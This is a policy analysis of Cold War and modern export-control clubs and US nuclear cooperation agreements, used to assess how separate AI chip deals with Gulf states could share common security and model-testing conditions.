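Western governments set up CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, in Paris in 1949. By the end, its 17 members were the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia. CoCom kept separate lists of weapons, nuclear items and industrial goods. A member that wanted to sell a listed item to the Soviet Union had to ask the committee for an exception, and a single objection was enough to block it.

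The veto kept members from undercutting one another. If the United States objected to the sale of a West German computer, the German company lost the order, but no French or British company could take it instead. However, according to Michael Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* (1992), the United States became the heaviest user of exceptions during the détente of the 1970s, which made it harder for Washington to ask the allies for restraint.

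A member could also ignore CoCom if it cared enough about the trade. In the early 1950s CoCom applied a longer list of restricted goods to China than to the Soviet Union. Britain wanted to end the difference, failed to persuade the United States, and announced in May 1957 that it would treat the two countries alike. Most of the other members soon did the same, and the United States did not punish them.

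Washington did try pressure outside the committee. Under a 1951 law, countries that shipped strategic goods to the Soviet bloc could lose American aid, but presidents used their power to exempt allies. In June 1982 President Reagan barred European companies from using American technology to supply a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts anyway, and Reagan lifted the ban in November. American control over the technology was not enough to make the allies block a pipeline they had never agreed was a security threat.

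### What the Toshiba-Kongsberg breach cost

In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company half-owned by the electronics group Toshiba, agreed to sell the Soviet Union four huge milling machines for about $17 million. The machines could shape a ship's propeller by moving their cutting tools along nine axes, and smoother propellers make submarines quieter. CoCom's list covered such machines, so Toshiba Machine told the Japanese government that it was exporting a simpler two-axis model. Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, an arms manufacturer owned by the Norwegian state, supplied the computer controls.

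CoCom learned of the sale in late 1985 from an employee of the trading company that had helped arrange it. By then the machines had reached a Leningrad shipyard. Japanese officials questioned Toshiba Machine and at first accepted its denial. They opened a serious investigation only in 1987, after the United States pressed them with more evidence.

The penalties came from governments acting separately, since CoCom had no power to impose any.

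| Who acted | Response |
|---|---|
| Japanese government | Banned Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year |
| Japanese court | Fined the company 2 million yen, then about $16,000; gave two managers suspended prison sentences |
| Toshiba, the parent company | Its chairman and president resigned |
| US Congress | Banned imports from Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading subsidiary for three years, and US government purchases from both groups |

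The court's fine was about a thousandth of the contract price, so Japanese criminal law would hardly have deterred another company. The threat to Toshiba's American business was much more serious. In June 1987 the Senate voted 92 to 5 to exclude all of Toshiba's products from the United States. Toshiba and American companies that relied on its components lobbied hard against this, and the law Congress passed in 1988 was much narrower. Japan also raised the maximum prison sentence for illegal exports from three years to five and the maximum export ban from one year to three.

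It is disputed how much the machines helped the Soviet navy, because it had started building quieter submarines before they arrived. But the affair shows how a supplier can keep leverage after delivery. In the simple model of chip deliveries, the supplier can threaten only to withhold later chips, so it has no threat left after the last delivery. Congress threatened Toshiba's access to the whole American market, which was worth far more than the contract and could still be restricted after the machines had arrived. Washington could similarly threaten G42's investments in the United States.

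The same affair suggests that Washington would find it hard to carry out the threat. American customers helped to weaken the sanctions on Toshiba, and Microsoft, which owns part of G42, would have similar reasons to defend it. The senators who voted 92 to 5 were also reacting to Soviet submarines, and a missing safety test would be unlikely to produce such a vote unless somebody had already been hurt.

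### Wassenaar leaves the decision to each member

CoCom closed in March 1994, after the Soviet Union, its main target, had dissolved. The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia. It now has 42 members, but China has never joined.

Wassenaar has common lists of weapons and dual-use goods, but no veto over exports. Its founding document makes each decision to approve or refuse a sale "the sole responsibility of each Participating State". Members report their refusals of the more sensitive dual-use items to the group, normally within 60 days. If a member approves a sale that is essentially the same as one another member refused in the previous three years, it must also report that within 60 days.

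Suppose France refuses to let a company sell a sensitive laser to a buyer in a non-member state, and the buyer then finds an Italian supplier. France could have blocked the Italian sale under CoCom's rules if the buyer was in a proscribed country. Wassenaar's rules allow Italy to approve the sale and tell France two months later, when the laser may already have arrived.

The looser rule made a wider membership possible, since Russia would never have accepted an American veto over its exports. But it also meant the club could not control sales to any particular country. A set of compute deals with a shared list of safety duties but no duty to consult would have the same weakness. Even if every government agreed on what counts as a dangerous model, one could still approve a model that another had just rejected.

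### How the no-undercut rule works

The Australia Group combines national decisions with a stronger duty to the other members. Australia proposed the group after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran in the 1980s, having bought many of the ingredients from Western companies. It first met in 1985 and has 43 members, including the European Union. Its no-undercut rule is a promise not to approve an export that another member has refused without consulting that member first. It works as follows:

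1. A company in one member state applies for a licence to sell a fermenter to a foreign laboratory.
2. Its government refuses, because it suspects the laboratory of working on biological weapons, and notifies the other members confidentially.
3. The laboratory orders a similar fermenter from a company in another member state, which applies for its own licence.
4. Officials there check the application against the earlier refusals. If the sale is "essentially identical", meaning similar equipment for the same recipient, they must consult the government that refused.
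5. That government explains its reasons and may share intelligence. The second government then makes its own decision.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has a similar rule. Neither rule lets the first government veto a sale, but both make it much harder for a buyer to take advantage of one government not knowing what another knows.

A hypothetical example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose each of five supplier states has an 80% chance of refusing a certain buyer and decides independently. A buyer that applies to all five in turn has a 67% chance of at least one approval (1 − 0.8⁵). If the first state refuses and shares its reasons, suppose each remaining state that would have approved the sale has a 90% chance of refusing instead. The buyer's chance of at least one approval then falls to about 26%, most of which is the 20% chance that the first state approves.

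The rule therefore works well against forum shopping, because one supplier's refusal still counts when the buyer tries another. The rule doesn't help if the buyer goes first to the government it knows is most lenient, because there is no earlier refusal to consult about. A buyer can also get around the rule by applying through a front company that officials don't recognise as the same recipient.

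The no-undercut rule would need some changes to work for compute deals. It now covers competing suppliers, but the United States controls most advanced chips, so developers would mainly shop around among host states and their operators. If an authority in Abu Dhabi refused to let a developer deploy a model that had failed a test, the developer could try Doha. A no-undercut rule would require the authority in Doha to ask why Abu Dhabi had refused before making its own decision.

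The no-undercut rule would also have to cover conditional approvals, not only refusals. A safety condition usually leads to an approval with duties attached, and the Australia Group's wording would not stop a second host from offering the same approval without those duties. Authorities would have to notify one another of the conditions they set, or of any application that a developer withdrew to avoid them.

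### The waiver for India

The Nuclear Suppliers Group comes closest of these clubs to setting shared safety conditions, because its members agree on what a buyer must do as well as which goods to control. Supplier states began meeting in 1975, the year after India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The group now has 48 members. Since 1992, its guidelines have allowed members to sell reactors and fuel to a state not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state only if international inspectors can check all of that state's nuclear material. Because France and Russia are both members, a buyer could not avoid this condition by choosing one supplier over the other.

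India would not accept inspections of its weapons programme, so the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) rule barred members from nuclear trade with it. In 2005 the United States, which wanted India as a strategic partner, promised to work for an exception. The NSG decides by consensus, and at a first meeting in August 2008 several members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, insisted on conditions such as an automatic end to trade if India tested another bomb. American leaders lobbied those governments directly. India publicly repeated its voluntary pause on testing, and on 6 September the group granted the waiver without the automatic cut-off.

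In return, India agreed to separate its civilian and military facilities, open the civilian ones to inspectors and follow the NSG's export guidelines. Supporters could reasonably argue that inspectors would now see more of India's programme than before. But the group had made an exception for the country whose test had led to its creation, and other states noticed. China, a member since 2004, later built more reactors in Pakistan, which also does not accept full inspections, without ever asking for a waiver. China said that an agreement made before it joined covered some of the reactors.

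Russia had already sidestepped the same condition without asking the other members for permission. In 2001 it shipped fuel to India's Tarapur reactors under an exception meant for safety emergencies. Almost all the other members objected, but Russia faced no penalty.

A common safety condition for compute deals would probably face this kind of pressure from the United States. Like India in 2008, the UAE has a strategic relationship with the United States that American officials value more than a uniform rule. Requiring consensus would at least force Washington to argue for an exception in front of other governments, which might obtain something in return for agreeing. BIS did not have to make that case to other governments when it removed the licence requirement for its chosen buyers in the UAE.

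### Did the clubs change what members exported?

There is little statistical evidence on how export-control clubs keep their members in line. Members keep most export refusals confidential, and ordinary trade figures do not distinguish controlled machine tools from uncontrolled ones. States that join a club also tend to be those that would have restricted the goods anyway, so simply comparing members with non-members would exaggerate the club's effect.

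In *COCOM Is Dead, Long Live COCOM* (1997), Richard Cupitt and Suzette Grillot compared the export-control policies of CoCom's members before and after it closed, and found that cooperation continued, and in some ways grew, without the veto. This is evidence that members shared a purpose, and it makes it harder to credit the veto for their earlier restraint. In *Balancing the National Interest* (1987), a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that export controls cost the American economy $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985. A member that restricts exports more than its allies do bears such losses partly for their benefit.

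GAO found in *Strategy Needed to Strengthen Multilateral Export Control Regimes* (2002) that members often reported their refusals late or not at all, and that the United States had failed to report some of its own. A no-undercut rule can't work if members don't know about each other's refusals. The findings are old, and members may have improved since, but reporting refusals is the easiest duty in the system. A government that fails to do it would probably also be slow to report the results of a model evaluation.

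The clubs have clearly made national laws more alike, because members copy the common lists into their own laws. It is much less certain whether the clubs stopped many exports that members would otherwise have approved.

### Chip controls without consensus

The United States imposed its October 2022 controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment alone rather than through Wassenaar, and American equipment makers complained that they were losing Chinese customers to Japanese and Dutch competitors. In January 2023 officials from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding to restrict exports of the most advanced machines, but they published no text.

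Each government then wrote its own rules. Japan began controlling 23 types of equipment on 23 July 2023, more than nine months after the American rules. The Dutch licence requirement for certain ASML lithography machines took effect on 1 September. Neither country named China in its rules, and both judged applications case by case. The United States, by contrast, generally refused exports to advanced Chinese factories and also restricted what American engineers could do there.

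Chinese companies used the delay to buy chipmaking machines. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14% in 2022 to 29% in 2023 and reached 49% in the first quarter of 2024. Most of the machines sold to China were older models that the Dutch rules did not cover, so these sales are not evidence that anyone broke the understanding. Still, the increase shows how much companies can buy between one supplier's rule and the next. An announced safety condition could cause a similar rush of chip orders before it took effect.

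The United States has encouraged allies to maintain export controls by reserving the option to impose its own. In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security extended American controls to more foreign-made machines that contain American technology. It exempted Japan, the Netherlands and about 30 other countries, which gave governments with adequate controls of their own a reason to keep them. This used leverage more carefully than the pipeline ban of 1982, because an ally could avoid the American rule by writing a similar one.

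Wassenaar had trouble updating its lists. Any change needs the agreement of all 42 members, including Russia, which became the target of the others' export controls when it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Members still agreed on minor changes, but proposals on quantum computers and advanced semiconductors stalled. Britain, France, Spain, Canada, Japan and others put similar controls into their national laws instead. In September 2024 the United States did the same and let exporters send these items without a licence to countries that had adopted equivalent controls. The European Commission added many of the items to the EU's list a year later.

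These parallel controls are probably the best recent evidence that separate governments can reach similar rules without a binding agreement. But they started from technical proposals that experts had discussed for years at Wassenaar, and engineers can define a quantum computer by its number of qubits and error rate. No equally settled definition exists for an adequately tested model, and no group of governments has spent years drafting one for export licences.

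### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is the newest American-led group and overlaps most with the compute deals. It aims to secure the supply chains behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed its founding declaration in December 2025. *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution*, by the Washington think tank ITIF, counts 25 signatories by August 2026. The UAE and Qatar are among them, and the EU joined in June, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

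The founding text, *The Pax Silica Declaration by countries attending the Pax Silica Summit* (2025, as published by the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources), contains few obligations. The signatories recognise that they should cooperate in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technologies, which leaves each government with its own policy. The declaration doesn't list goods or set a procedure for a sale that another signatory has refused. It mentions frontier models only as one part of the supply chain, alongside minerals and logistics, and calls trustworthy systems "essential" without describing them. The *MDDI Statement on Singapore’s Participation at the Pax Silica Summit* (2025), from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes the declaration as non-binding.

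NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* prints a tougher version of the text, which refers to "coordinating" enforcement instead of cooperating on it, and to keeping technology from "countries or entities of concern". Neither phrase appears in the Australian copy or in the *Pax Silica Declaration* on the Lithuanian government's website. NE Global probably printed an earlier draft, in which case the signatories removed the wording closest to a common export policy.

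Pax Silica's main statement on AI policy leans against safety conditions. In June 2026, 35 countries signed a separate declaration on AI opportunity that commits them to favor pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Jacob Helberg, the US official who leads Pax Silica, said at the signing that "governments should not approach AI primarily through the lens of restriction", as The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* reports.

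The National reports that the Commerce Department that month made Anthropic disable access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for "any foreign national", which would include the citizens of every Pax Silica partner. Anthropic said the department was worried about the models being compromised. Helberg spoke of a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced models. The United States evidently acts on dangers from particular models, but Pax Silica's founding declaration would not have required it to consult its partners first.

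The San Francisco Declaration of 15 November 2026 goes further on security. Its ten signatories are the original seven states plus India, Qatar and the UAE. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026), which draws on a State Department release, describes a shared framework for identifying sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure. Sensitive technologies are goods, software and knowledge whose theft or illicit transfer could give a hostile actor a military advantage or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, energy networks and communications systems.

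Officials would still have to decide whether a particular chip or model fits these definitions, whereas CoCom's and Wassenaar's lists specify performance limits that a customs officer can check. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reports that before the signing, EU countries objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and risks to their regulatory autonomy. No EU state signed, including the Netherlands, where ASML is based.

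| | CoCom | Wassenaar | Australia Group and NSG | Pax Silica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Two broad categories |
| Who decides on a sale | All members, for exceptions | Each member | Each member | Each member |
| After another member's refusal | No sale | Member may approve, then report it | Member must consult before approving | No published rule |

The declaration proposes five working groups, on pro-innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, security hubs, and AI security and resilience. The security and resilience group could draft a control list or a no-undercut rule if members wanted one, and would be the natural place to discuss protecting model weights. No group's title mentions model testing or incident reporting, and neither does the State Department's account of the declaration. The pro-innovation group may well treat testing or reporting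 requirements as obstacles.

Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration creates no trade bans or treaty obligations. *A Political Pact Cannot Put Brakes on Global AI Cooperation* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, dismisses it as bloc politics. The newspaper has an obvious interest in the group's failure, but it quotes Spain's Elcano Royal Institute, which fairly describes the first declaration as shared principles "still without an implementation mechanism".

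The most concrete project so far is a system that would verify cargo cryptographically and use AI to identify risky shipments, starting in Panama. The State Department invited bids for it in August 2026. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the department offered up to $50 million, although the public listing showed total funding of $0. The outlet had not confirmed an award by mid-November. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* suggests that real-time tracking could help enforce export controls on AI chips. Tracking might catch servers being shipped to the wrong port, but it would not detect a developer in Abu Dhabi skipping a safety test.

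It may be too early to judge Pax Silica by its first year. The Nuclear Suppliers Group did not control dual-use goods or require full inspections until 1992, 17 years after its first meeting and after inspectors had uncovered Iraq's secret weapons programme. Pax Silica could add rules after a similar shock. Its members already include the UAE and Qatar, which host large American compute projects, and Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, whose AI institutes could help write a test.

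For now, the bargaining takes place in bilateral agreements. Bean describes Pax Silica as a hub-and-spoke system that combines a general declaration with separate agreements between Washington and each partner. Qatar signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November and concluded its deal for up to 300,000 chips eight days later. The number of chips, their recipients and the security requirements are all in the chip deal, and the other eight signatories have no published right to see its terms or object to them.

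## What do bilateral nuclear supply agreements show?

The United States has supplied civilian nuclear technology through separate bilateral agreements since 1955. Unlike the chip deals, these agreements share core conditions set by statute, and Congress can review each agreement before it takes effect. The newest, with Saudi Arabia, shows how consistent the terms remain when the US government badly wants a deal.

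### What every agreement must contain

The agreements are called "123 agreements" after section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The United States can't export reactors, their critical parts or reactor fuel without one, according to *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries*, a guide for Congress (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026). An agreement permits trade but doesn't guarantee it, and each export still needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The Gulf chip deals similarly combine a framework with export licences, but the Commerce Department has no statute specifying what a chip framework must contain.

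The conditions are mainly meant to keep buyers from making weapons. Enrichment and reprocessing cause the most concern because both can produce either reactor fuel or material for a bomb's core. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, from under 1% in nature to as much as 5% for most power reactors and about 90% for weapons. Reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel.

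A buyer that the law does not recognise as a nuclear-weapon state must accept nine conditions:

1. Safeguards, the inspections and accounts that check for diversion to weapons, apply permanently to everything supplied.
2. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) applies safeguards to all the buyer's nuclear material, whoever supplied it.
3. The buyer uses nothing supplied for nuclear explosives or any other military purpose.
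4. The United States can demand its supplies back if the buyer explodes a nuclear device or ends its safeguards agreement.
5. The buyer passes nothing on without American consent.
6. The buyer keeps the material physically secure.
7. The buyer gets American consent before enriching or reprocessing the material.
8. The United States approves the storage of plutonium and highly enriched uranium.
9. The same terms cover anything the buyer builds with sensitive nuclear technology from the United States.

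The limits on resale and the duty to guard the material serve the same purpose as security conditions in a chip licence. The limits on enrichment and military use are closer to safety conditions, because they restrict what even a trusted buyer may do with the goods.

### How Congress limits the differences

Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review an agreement. If the agreement meets all nine conditions, it takes effect unless Congress passes a resolution against it, which the President can veto. If the President wants to exempt a buyer from any condition, both houses must vote in favour.

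This makes it much harder to go below the legal minimum than to meet it. Suppose a president has the support of only 45 of the 100 senators. An agreement that meets the nine conditions would still take effect, because overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, but an agreement that drops one of the conditions would fail.

Congress can also add its own conditions. It approved an agreement with China in 1985 but blocked export licences until the President certified that China would use the supplies peacefully. After the Tiananmen Square crackdown, it suspended cooperation and demanded a further certification. President Clinton signed the certifications in January 1998, so the agreement went unused for more than 12 years. By contrast, the BIS rule that exempted selected UAE buyers from chip licence requirements took effect the day it went on display.

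The statute still allows agreements to vary a lot. It requires American consent to enrichment, but the United States is free to give it. One agreement can therefore ban enrichment and another can prepare for it, while both meet all nine conditions.

### The UAE's stricter agreement

The UAE accepted terms well beyond the minimum. It signed an agreement with the Bush administration in January 2009 and a revised version with the Obama administration in May. According to the official papers in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), the two governments revised it mainly to add a ban on enrichment and reprocessing anywhere in the UAE. No other American partner had accepted such a ban in a 123 agreement. The UAE also had to bring into force an Additional Protocol, which gives IAEA inspectors wider access, before the United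 States would license any exports.

American officials came to call these terms, Washington's strictest, the "gold standard", but American pressure only partly explains why the UAE accepted them. The UAE had no plans to do what they prohibited. It had already announced in 2008 that it would buy its fuel abroad, and the agreement turned that policy into a legal duty.

Two other clauses address weaknesses in chip licences. One, like the survival clauses in investment treaties, keeps the main conditions in force after the agreement ends, for as long as the supplies remain usable and in the UAE. The other lets the United States take back its supplies after a serious breach, including a breach of the enrichment ban, if it pays fair market value for them.

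A right of return could preserve some leverage after the last delivery, when the host in the earlier model no longer has a reason to comply with a condition. Suppose the delivered chips are worth 200 to the host, the supplier detects half of all breaches, and half of its demands for return succeed. The host's expected loss from a breach is then 50. If the supplier must pay 120 for the used chips, the expected loss falls to 20. Chips are easier to ship back than a nuclear reactor, but a host could refuse to return either.

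In a minute attached to the agreement, the United States also promises the UAE terms "no less favorable in scope and effect" than those of any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East. The clause follows one in a 1981 agreement with Egypt. If another state in the region gets better terms, the UAE can ask for the details and for talks on amending its own agreement.

This provision is much weaker than the most-favoured-nation clauses that Maffezini and other investors used before tribunals. The UAE can't claim the better terms automatically, and the agreement leaves disputes to negotiation unless both sides choose another method. The UAE has a right to details, but Washington can withhold any that US law or its agreement with the other state keeps confidential.

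### Saudi Arabia asks for more

Saudi Arabia wanted the technology that the UAE had given up. In 2019, its energy minister said, "We want to go for the full cycle", including enrichment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Prospects for U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Energy Cooperation*. Talks continued for more than a decade because Riyadh would not renounce enrichment or accept an Additional Protocol. The Biden administration was also interested in an agreement, partly because Saudi Arabia had made nuclear cooperation a condition for normalizing relations with Israel, according to Brookings' *A way forward on a US-Saudi civil nuclear agreement*.

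The Trump administration dropped both demands and announced an agreement on 22 July 2026. The Arms Control Association (2026), a Washington group that opposes the deal, analysed the text sent to Congress in August. The two governments will spend two years studying whether to enrich uranium in Saudi Arabia. If they then agree in writing, enrichment could begin at up to 5%, and the limit could rise to 20% after a second study. The higher limit matters because enriching uranium to 20% takes most of the work needed to reach 90%.

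The IAEA will carry out extra inspections in Saudi Arabia under a bilateral safeguards agreement instead of an Additional Protocol. Inspectors can enter "covered sites", where Saudi Arabia and the United States cooperate, with 24 hours' notice. Elsewhere they have only the access that Saudi Arabia's ordinary safeguards agreement allows. If inspectors suspected a secret centrifuge workshop with no American involvement, an Additional Protocol would let them ask to visit it, but under the Saudi arrangement they might first have to negotiate. An AI safety condition that covered only one data centre would have a similar gap.

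Supporters fairly point out that few countries ever met the gold standard. Menton (2026), in *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*, counts only two of the 26 agreements in force that meet it, those with the UAE and Taiwan. But the Saudi terms depart much more clearly from existing agreements on inspections. Every current partner except Argentina and Brazil has an Additional Protocol, and those two belong to a regional inspection system.

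Supporters also say that Russia or China would otherwise win the business. Menton agrees that both would like to sell reactors but notes that neither has shown much interest in selling enrichment technology. The Arms Control Association also doubts the commercial benefits, noting that no American company has sold India a reactor since the 2008 US-India agreement. Two letters accompanying the Saudi deal are confidential, so outsiders can't fully judge what Washington received for its concessions. One of them reportedly gives American suppliers some exclusive rights.

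The US President has contradicted parts of his own agreement with Saudi Arabia. The National's *How US conditions on Saudi nuclear accord could torpedo the deal* (2026) quotes his post saying "There will be no enrichment of material!" He also said that approval depended on Saudi Arabia joining the Abraham Accords, under which several Arab states recognised Israel, but the agreement contains no such condition.

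On 8 December the Senate voted 50 to 49 against taking up a resolution to block the U.S.-Saudi nuclear agreement, according to Inquisitr's *Senate defeats Democratic bid to block Trump's Saudi nuclear deal, 50-49* (2026). Three Republicans joined the Democrats in voting to take it up. Trump would probably have vetoed the resolution if it had passed. The agreement is due to take effect on 14 December. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) predicts that the new Congress, in which Democrats will control both houses, will be able to make the agreement harder to carry out, for example by restricting licences, as Congress did with China.

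The Saudi case is good evidence that a legal minimum lasts longer than a policy. The administration abandoned two long-standing demands that were not among the nine conditions, but it submitted the agreement as meeting all nine. Meeting the minimum also required fairly little extra from Saudi Arabia, which already had to accept IAEA safeguards under a separate treaty. A compute statute that imposed burdensome safety duties would face more resistance.

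### What the UAE could now demand

Once the Saudi agreement is in force, the UAE will have a strong case that its own terms are less favourable, because it is barred from enriching uranium while Saudi Arabia may get permission within a few years. The UAE could ask to replace its ban with a similar study. Its Additional Protocol would remain because it is an agreement with the IAEA.

The United States could refuse, but it has less to withhold than it did in 2009 because the UAE's four power reactors are already running. The UAE could also decide that buying fuel is still cheaper and keep the ban. In a CNN story carried by KQ2, the Israeli analyst Yoel Guzansky predicted that the Saudi deal would weaken the Emirati model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Saudi Nuclear Deal Would Set a Dangerous New Proliferation Precedent* asks whether the next buyer would want the same relaxed terms.

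In 2015, after world powers agreed to let Iran keep some enrichment, the American congressman Ed Royce said the UAE's ambassador had told him that the UAE "no longer felt bound" by its own pledge not to enrich. Dawn reports that the ambassador did not say the UAE would abandon the pledge. The parity promise did not apply, because the Iran deal was not a 123 agreement. A host with strict terms may therefore resent a neighbour's lighter ones even when no parity clause applies. G42 could react the same way if Humain received better terms for chips.

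### Other kinds of exception

India needed an exception from the American statute as well as the Nuclear Suppliers Group's waiver. In 2006, Congress passed a law that let the President waive the requirement for safeguards on all of India's nuclear material. The agreement then gave India consent to reprocess American-supplied fuel, provided it built a dedicated plant under IAEA safeguards.

South Korea's 2015 agreement with the United States allows it to enrich uranium to below 20% if a joint commission later approves. Washington opposed using this option for a decade, then reversed its position in November 2025. The two governments are now negotiating the scope of a Korean programme, which will not use American technology. Deferring a decision lets negotiators finish an agreement, but it also lets a later administration loosen the terms without changing the text.

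| Partner | Enrichment and reprocessing | Additional Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| UAE (2009) | Banned on its territory | Required before exports |
| Vietnam (2014) | Preamble states an intention to buy fuel abroad | In force |
| Japan (1988) | Long-term advance consent to reprocess used fuel | In force |
| South Korea (2015) | Enrichment below 20% if a joint commission agrees | In force |
| India (2008) | Reprocessing at a dedicated plant under safeguards | In force, though critics call it weak |
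| Saudi Arabia (2026) | Enrichment possible after joint studies | Not required; extra inspections at covered sites |

### What the nuclear deals can rely on

Almost every state belongs to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept IAEA safeguards, and all members must require safeguards on the nuclear material they export. Saudi Arabia would therefore still have IAEA inspectors if it bought a Russian reactor instead of an American one, whereas no treaty would require Humain to test its models if it bought Huawei chips instead of Nvidia's.

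The nuclear agreements also share an inspectorate. The UAE's agreement relies on IAEA safeguards rather than its own inspection service, and even the unusual Saudi arrangement uses IAEA staff. The IAEA also helps keep interpretation consistent. Before the United States punishes the UAE for breaking its safeguards duties, it must give "due consideration" to whether the IAEA's governing board has acted against the country. No comparable outside body would advise BIS on whether Humain had broken a safety condition.

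Finally, inspectors can measure nuclear material. Suppose a reprocessing plant starts the year with 1,000 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships out 150. It should have 1,050 kilograms left. If inspectors find only 1,042, the missing 8 kilograms are roughly what the IAEA considers enough for one bomb. But the difference may be a measurement error, since an error of 1% in measuring the stock would be more than 10 kilograms.

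The same arithmetic works for chips but not for models, because someone can copy a model's weights without anything going missing from the accounts. Inspectors can also use instruments to distinguish uranium enriched to 5% from uranium enriched to 20%, while evaluators have no agreed scale for how dangerous a model is.

Measurement has not solved every nuclear problem. Iraq complied with safeguards at many of its declared sites while it worked on a bomb elsewhere. States created the Additional Protocol in 1997 largely because safeguards had failed to detect that work.

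### Did the bilateral agreements come first?

Supporters of separate compute deals can reply that the United States began without any of these supports. President Eisenhower proposed sharing civilian nuclear technology in his "Atoms for Peace" speech of December 1953. Kerr and Nikitin date the first U.S. agreements with Canada and Taiwan to 1955, two years before the IAEA began work, and those with Australia and South Korea to 1956. Seven of today's partners had an agreement before the NPT opened for signature.

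In the early years, American officials carried out the safeguards themselves. They could review a reactor's design, demand records and visit the site. The IAEA adopted its first safeguards system in 1961. Two years later, the United States and Japan agreed to transfer their bilateral safeguards to the agency, and other partners made similar arrangements.

The older system of American inspections survives as a backup to international safeguards. If the IAEA stopped applying safeguards in the UAE, the 2009 US-UAE agreement would let American inspectors examine designs, require records and take their own measurements. A compute deal could start with American inspectors and provide for an international body to replace them once one exists.

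American conditions have also gone beyond the rules that suppliers shared at the time. Congress required safeguards on all of a buyer's nuclear material in 1978, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the same rule only in 1992. The UAE agreement made an Additional Protocol a condition of supply in 2009. Two years later the group adopted a similar condition for enrichment and reprocessing technology, though it allowed a regional system as a substitute. This sequence doesn't prove that American deals caused the later rules, because the discovery of Iraq's secret programme strongly influenced the 1992 decision and the United States had long campaigned for the Additional Protocol.

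The history partly supports the reply, since bilateral agreements can start before a common system exists and later become part of it. But Eisenhower had proposed an international agency in the same speech, so the first agreements were never meant to work alone for long. His motives were also partly strategic. *US-Saudi Nuclear Deal*, from the Middle East Institute, NUS, describes Atoms for Peace as a way to keep developing countries out of the Soviet sphere, much as Washington now wants to keep the Gulf away from Chinese technology.

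The early agreements also did damage before the common system closed their gaps. India's 1974 nuclear test relied on a Canadian reactor that used heavy water from the United States. India had promised both governments to use their supplies for peaceful purposes, but no inspectors had the right to check, and India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion". Later agreements removed that excuse. The UAE's, for example, expressly excludes nuclear explosives from its definition of peaceful purposes. The published promises of "responsible" AI in the Gulf deals are as vague as India's promise was.

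## What would make separate compute deals add up to one regime?

American nuclear agreements share a minimum set of requirements because Congress wrote it into law. The nearest equivalent for AI chips was a BIS regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government withdrew two days before exporters had to comply.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS released the rule on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It required a licence to send advanced chips to any country, with exceptions that depended mainly on the buyer's location. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* describes three groups of countries. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, had no caps, about 120 other countries could import limited amounts, and adversaries such as China and Russia were barred from buying.

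A country in the middle group, such as the UAE, could import a total of about 50,000 H100s from 2025 to 2027, or twice as many if its government agreed to align its export controls and technology security with American ones. Small orders did not count towards the cap. *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (Mince, 2025) puts the limit for these at 26.9 million units of total processing performance per buyer per year, or roughly 1,700 H100s.

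Operators that met common standards for cybersecurity, physical security, and the screening of staff and customers could get much more computing power. A company approved for one country could receive the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s there by the end of 2027. An approved American cloud company could place up to 7% of its AI computing power in any one country in the middle group.

These quotas were tighter than some of the later deals, but not all. If Qatar's chips are similar to GB300s, the 100,000 for QAI equal about 250,000 H100s and could have fitted within the quota for one approved company, although the Qatar deal runs a year longer. G42's reported share of 100,000 chips a year would have exceeded the same quota in its second year. The larger difference is that every approved operator would have had to meet the same published standards, whereas nobody outside the negotiations can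 compare the Qatari and Saudi terms.

The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. It would have made security conditions uniform, but it did not add a safety condition like the duty discussed here to test models for dangerous capabilities.

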